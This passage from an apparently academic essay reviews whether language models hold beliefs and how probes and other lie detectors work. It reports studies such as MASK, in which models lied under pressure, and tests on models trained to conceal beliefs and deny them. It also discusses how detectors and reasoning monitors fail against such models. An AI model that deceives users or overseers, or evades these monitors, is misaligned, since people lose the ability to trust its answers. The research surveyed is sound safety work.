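None of this shows that a good probe is impossible or that models lack beliefs. The argument is that consistency cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth, but a particular probe may still have found it, and a poor probe can miss beliefs that are there. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested telling the model to think hard about a sentence before probing it, in case this made any marking of truth easier to find. They also suggested labeling sentences with chances instead of facts, so that a probe could be trained on uncertain cases too. For example, if the prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, researchers can label "The ball drawn is purple" with 0.4.

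Better probes have since appeared. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge, for example, whether one statement follows from another or whether a response is safe. A probe trained under the ordinary question fell to about chance when they negated the question. They compared the activations for the same material under different instructions, found the few directions in which the activations differed, and removed those directions from the probe. AUROC under the negated question rose from 0.504 to 0.827 for whether a statement follows, and from 0.480 to 0.891 for safety. Much of the apparent absence of a judgement was therefore due to interference from the instructions about how to express it. Jang and colleagues still used labels to train the original probe, so they can't rule out that it reads something that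 merely accompanies the judgement.

Even with a good probe, a difference between the probe's reading and the model's output would not necessarily mean the model is lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the two on three sets of questions, using the small models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate, by less than one percentage point in some cases and by more than 20 in another. In many of the disagreements, the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure, which Liu and colleagues call confabulation. In others, the probe was unsure and the model was confidently right. Averaging the two was often more accurate than using either alone, which makes little sense if one is the model's real opinion and the other is a lie.

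A lie would look more like a model giving a confidently wrong answer while the probe is confidently correct. Liu and colleagues found a substantial number of these cases in only one of the three sets, and the probes also made many errors on that set. They add that even this pattern isn't enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

### Tests of newer models

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure lying without looking inside the model. They first put a model under pressure to state something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that would prefer the fact to be different. They then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. A model that is sincerely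 wrong gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure, so it counts as honest.

Across 1,500 examples, Ren and colleagues found that Grok 2 lied 63% of the time, GPT-4o 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but were, if anything, less honest under pressure. This is useful evidence that more knowledgeable models aren't necessarily more honest. But MASK measures belief through self-reports, which Levinstein and Herrmann distrusted. Smolin and Wilder give some support for using self-reports, since the probabilities that capable models state predict their decisions well. Still, MASK would miss lies by a model that had a reason to give the same false answer to the neutral questions, as a dangerous model might well have.

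Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested four detectors that might catch such a model. One was another language model that read the first model's written reasoning as well as its answer. Two were probes. The first probe was trained on the activations of models told to be honest or deceptive, and the second, called Did-You-Lie, read the model's activations as it answered a follow-up question about whether it had just lied. The fourth detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspicious answer and checked its probabilities of "yes" and "no" for a pattern that would indicate lying.

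Cooney and coauthors first told 31 models to give false answers to trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to conceal something. One model took every user to be a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied having any view about the user's gender. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. The score of the probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions fell from 0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained ones. The score of the detector based on unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and that of Did-You-Lie fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

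Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the cut-off that had separated prompted lies no longer worked. The language model that read the reasoning did much better, with 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They expect this method to become less reliable if more capable models can control what they write in their reasoning.

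von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found out more about what existing probes respond to. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of eight earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers always came with the instruction to play the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising that instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction, Did-You-Lie fell from 0.90 to 0.33, and another probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Two of the others hardly changed.

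In another test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule, for example by using round brackets instead of square ones, while the wrong answer followed the rule. Seven of the eight probes scored below chance. The eighth did well only because it gave inverted results on several of the other tests. The probes had apparently learned to treat obedience as a sign of honesty. Levinstein and Herrmann had predicted this kind of substitution, and von Klinski and colleagues present their results as evidence for some of the pair's concerns.

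They also built a probe that avoids these mistakes by adding training examples in which the model is told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.98 on the characters' answers, hardly changed when both answers followed the same instruction, and made no errors on the test with brackets. This is a real advance, but it is less clear that the probe reads beliefs. The researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so in their data the model's beliefs always match the truth. A probe that tracked accepted fact would do just as well, but it would wrongly classify a sincerely mistaken model as lying.

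I would therefore keep the 2023 title, though for somewhat different reasons.

The negation failure is a weaker objection now that probes on stronger models can pass that test. A more serious problem is the difficulty of separating truth from properties that correlate with it, since researchers have repeatedly found probes that track something other than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test their new probe on models trained to conceal what they believe, and Did-You-Lie was much less accurate on such models than on prompted lies. For now, a detector can give an auditor good reason to examine a model more closely, but it can't establish that the model is honest.

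Showing that a better probe works will also be difficult. A fair test needs models that are known to be lying, but a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may be repeating it with no belief either way. Cooney and coauthors examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. To show that a model is lying, testers must already have a way to find out what it believes, so their tests will tend to leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

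## What an inner state must do to count as a belief

To test a lie detector, we need some idea of what would count as finding a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They apply these to states inside the model, whereas decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices.

### Why look inside first

Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and others showed how choices can reveal beliefs. Suppose a person's preferences among gambles are orderly enough. For instance, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. An observer can then use her preferences to work out a set of credences and utilities on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

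Paying for forecasts is more direct. Under the Brier score, a person with a credence of 0.7 in rain does best to announce 0.7, and a little algebra shows why. If she announces x, she expects to get, in dollars,

0.7 × (1 − (1 − x)²) + 0.3 × (1 − x²) = 0.79 − (x − 0.7)²

The term (x − 0.7)² is zero only if she announces 0.7, so any other answer costs her money on average. Announcing 0.9 would cost her 4 cents. Some natural-looking rules don't make 0.7 her best answer. If she received x dollars for rain and 1 − x dollars for no rain, she would expect 0.3 + 0.4x dollars, so she would do best to announce that rain was certain.

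The calculation assumes that she wants the money, so it doesn't apply to a model. Developers could use the Brier score as a reward in training, but training changes the model, so its reports might match events better without revealing what it believed before.

Behavioural evidence also seemed scarce in 2024, and LLMs don't share the evolutionary and cultural history that helps people understand one another, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. But researchers have full access to a model's activations and can start each test from exactly the same state, which no psychologist can do with a person. The argument for looking inside a model therefore rests on what evidence is available, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require inner representations.

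### The four standards

Accuracy means that what a probe extracts from the representation should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If the representation gives credences, researchers can measure accuracy with a rule such as the Brier score. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why LLMs perform so well. If a model's internal labels of true and false were mostly wrong and this made no difference to its performance, there would be little point in calling them beliefs.

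Donald Davidson and David Lewis used a similar idea, the principle of charity, for interpreting people. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Without this assumption, it would be hard to connect her words to anything. The interpreter need not assume that she is right about monetary policy. Lewis would also attribute to her the mistakes that we would have made with her evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer truth as the standard, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They allow that Lewis's version might suit a model trained on specially selected or artificial text.

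Accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found a belief, because a probe for "true and commonly believed" would also be accurate on the settled questions that researchers can check.

Coherence means that the model's beliefs should fit together, with credences that at least roughly obey the probability axioms. If a model has a credence of 0.8 in rain and 0.7 in a late train, it should have a credence of 0.2 in no rain and between 0.5 and 0.7 in rain and a late train together. A method for measuring credences therefore has to work on combinations of sentences as well as on simple ones. It also has to give the same result for sentences that differ only in wording, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

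Part of the reason for requiring coherence comes from decision theory, which has many arguments that rational credences obey the probability axioms. The requirement is also practical, because if two wordings of the same claim gave very different readings, nobody could say what the model believed. But coherence has the same weakness as contrast-consistent search, since other properties, such as being believed by most people, can be just as coherent as truth.

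Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job candidates. A model that marked truth in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers would fail this requirement, even if a separate probe could read each. With a uniform representation, researchers could test a probe on questions they can answer and then use it on questions they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since part of its purpose is to make the representation useful to us. They concede that a model could track truth differently for different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity isn't sufficient for belief, because a model might mark popular opinion, rather than truth, in the same way for every subject.

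A representation could meet all three of these standards and still not be a belief. If an uncle's tips about which shares will rise or fall are wrong four times out of five, his niece can reverse every tip and be right four times out of five. Her forecasts are as coherent as his tips, since she has only swapped "rise" and "fall", and the method works equally well for banks and airlines. But her forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he puts his own money on the original tips. She has extracted information from him that he doesn't use, and a probe can do the same with a model.

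The use requirement rules out such cases because the model must rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it determines its output. As with Othello-GPT, researchers can test this by editing the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. The researchers then take the activations that mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, push them towards false, and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper as some protection, this is evidence that it was using the marking as a belief, because the newspaper is a sensible choice for someone who wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas don't work. If it recommends the apple, the edit might just have damaged the model.

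Use is hard to test thoroughly because nobody understands the model's overall procedure for choosing its output. A liar and an honest speaker both benefit from true beliefs but will say different things, so predicting how a belief affects the output requires some knowledge of the model's goals. Influence on the output also isn't enough to make something a belief, since an instruction to answer in French has such influence and isn't a belief.

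The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had already proposed three criteria for deciding when a model represents a feature of language, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the feature, the model must use them in its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the feature. Herrmann and Levinstein match the first two to accuracy and use. They consider the third redundant, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in Harding's list, because a representation of whether a noun is plural doesn't have to obey the probability axioms.

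All four standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold. The better a representation meets the standards, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. If a model had no such representation, they would find it unhelpful, or much less helpful, to say that it had beliefs. This is a judgement about what explains the model well, so it is weaker than a claim that the model cannot believe anything.

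### Beliefs that change during a conversation

People's beliefs usually stay much the same from one day to the next and change for a reason. On the standard Bayesian view, when someone learns E, her new credence in any claim should equal her old credence in that claim given E. Suppose her credence that it rained overnight is 0.3, and she thinks the street would certainly be wet after rain and would have a 0.1 chance of being wet otherwise. If she sees a wet street, her credence in rain should rise to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.81.

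Herrmann and Levinstein decided not to require anything like this of LLMs. Philosophers agree much less about how beliefs should change over time than about how they should fit together at one time, and in 2024 there were no sophisticated methods for using probes to follow a model's beliefs over time. It also wasn't clear how stable beliefs should be during training, which is supposed to change the model. Herrmann and Levinstein thought it might be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation.

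Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told Gemma it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer, the probe's readings flipped too. So they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data to keep it from only tracking which answer the instructions called for.

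The new probe still failed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was about whether a model was conscious. In the other, a model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation, so that false answers looked more factual than true ones. Gemma's own answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

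Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, doubt that Gemma had changed its mind. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings went back and forth with the speaker. The readings hardly changed after a plainly fictional story about a civilisation inside the sun. This looks more like playing a role than updating on evidence. But the researchers took their readings after supplying an answer, and they note that this makes it difficult to check whether the model uses the representation. The probe may have detected what the current character would call true, and Gemma may or may not have had a steadier representation of truth elsewhere.

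A probe that works at the start of a conversation can therefore be wrong by the end. Herrmann and Levinstein could treat this as a failure of uniformity by counting different conversations as different domains. But that would not distinguish a model that has learned something from one that has changed roles, since the probe's readings may change in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need a standard for how beliefs should respond to evidence.

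### Tests of the standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four standards. They used linear probes both on the main stream of activations that runs through a model's layers and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering their activations along directions the probes found reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their findings support attributing beliefs to LLMs on some standard philosophical accounts.

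That favourable result makes the weak evidence against uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein cited in 2024 look less important. That evidence came from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who had found different directions for truth in positive and negative statements about cities. But moderate coherence is still a shortfall, because failure to handle rewording was one of the problems that led to the standards. The result on use also depends on whether steering produced the behaviour that a different belief would produce, as in the umbrella example. Any other change in behaviour would be much weaker evidence.

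Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question whether a probe should sort every statement into true or false. People know that Bissau is not in Congo, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may have no view. To imitate this ignorance, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and added them to true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They tested probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

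Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labeled the invented ones true or false, even though the researchers had given them a way to abstain. A new probe with three categories did better, including on subjects outside its training. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, as they would be if a model placed every statement on a single scale.

A third category is compatible with coherence. If a model treats a claim as true when its credence in it is at least 0.9, and as false when its credence in the negation is at least 0.9, then it treats a claim with a credence of 0.5 as neither, and the two credences still add up to 1. But someone can have a credence of 0.5 in heads because she knows that a coin is fair, or in a claim about a drug because she has never heard of it, and the number alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad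 add that a probe's score of 0.5 might also mean that the probe has failed to find anything. Their third category is similarly ambiguous, since it might partly reflect unfamiliar names. They say that their invented statements need further checking as a stand-in for what models don't know.

They tested use by taking an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and pushing the activations along a probe's truth direction. They then measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random ending of the same length. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.44 for the new probe and 0.16 for a common true-or-false probe. Another older probe scored 0.41 but was worse at classifying statements and transferred poorly to new subjects. A direction can therefore influence the output in roughly the right way and still do badly on accuracy and uniformity,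 so it makes sense to test the standards together.

### Whether behaviour should come first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that the four standards can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. An engineer designing a bridge may accept that every lane will be full of lorries while believing that this will almost never happen. Acceptances guide action, can apply to many subjects and have to be fairly coherent, so researchers might find one with a probe and mistake it for a belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by observing how they change across situations. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, but the engineer might accept something quite different about traffic when planning a Sunday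 drive.

Friedman and Duede compare looking for beliefs inside a model to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, which would never lead anyone to discover flight. They would start with how models behave across different prompts, tools and conversations. They don't reject work on activations, but they doubt that it provides even the largest part of the explanation.

The best reply is that the use requirement already takes behaviour into account, and that looking inside the model could make Friedman and Duede's own test more precise. In the umbrella example, researchers could raise the stakes by telling the model that the user is carrying an irreplaceable manuscript, or provide evidence about the umbrella by saying that it is full of holes. They could then check whether each change affected the model's answer, its internal representation of whether the umbrella would keep the user dry, or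 both. A belief should change in response to the holes but not the manuscript. Lampinen and colleagues have already used probes to compare contexts, so the method isn't limited to isolated sentences. But Herrmann and Levinstein don't say which patterns of use distinguish belief from acceptance, so the objection succeeds on that point.

Uniformity raises a different worry. Two models might track truth equally well, one using a single direction for every subject and the other using several. It would be strange if only the first had beliefs because its representations were easier for us to read. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that uniformity doesn't require a single direction. For example, probes for complicated sentences tend to work better on later layers, and a method that specified which layer to read for each sentence could still count as uniform. The standard is also worth keeping because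 without it researchers could use a new probe for every subject. Each probe might then pick up a different property that happened to correlate with truth in its subject, and the set would look accurate without having found any belief. Uniformity is therefore easier to defend as a condition on good evidence of belief than as a condition on belief itself.

The premise that behavioural evidence is scarce is less plausible now that coding agents and Smolin and Wilder's experiments provide such evidence. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) also had models choose between pairs of profiles with graded attributes to see whether their choices followed a systematic pattern. Behaviour is also the main evidence available to outsiders studying closed models, whose activations only the developers can read.

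However, more behavioural evidence does not always make beliefs easier to identify. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, asked models to choose between a safe and a risky investment after showing them images unrelated to the returns. Positive images made the models choose the risky investment 16.8 percentage points more often, but hardly changed their stated probability that it was good. An observer who saw only the choices might conclude that the images had made the models more optimistic, but judging by the stated probabilities, they changed something else, perhaps the models' willingness to take risks. If researchers found an internal representation of how likely the investment was to be good, they could check whether the images changed it. Looking inside a model can still help in cases like this, even with plenty of behaviour to study, but there is no longer much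 reason to start there.
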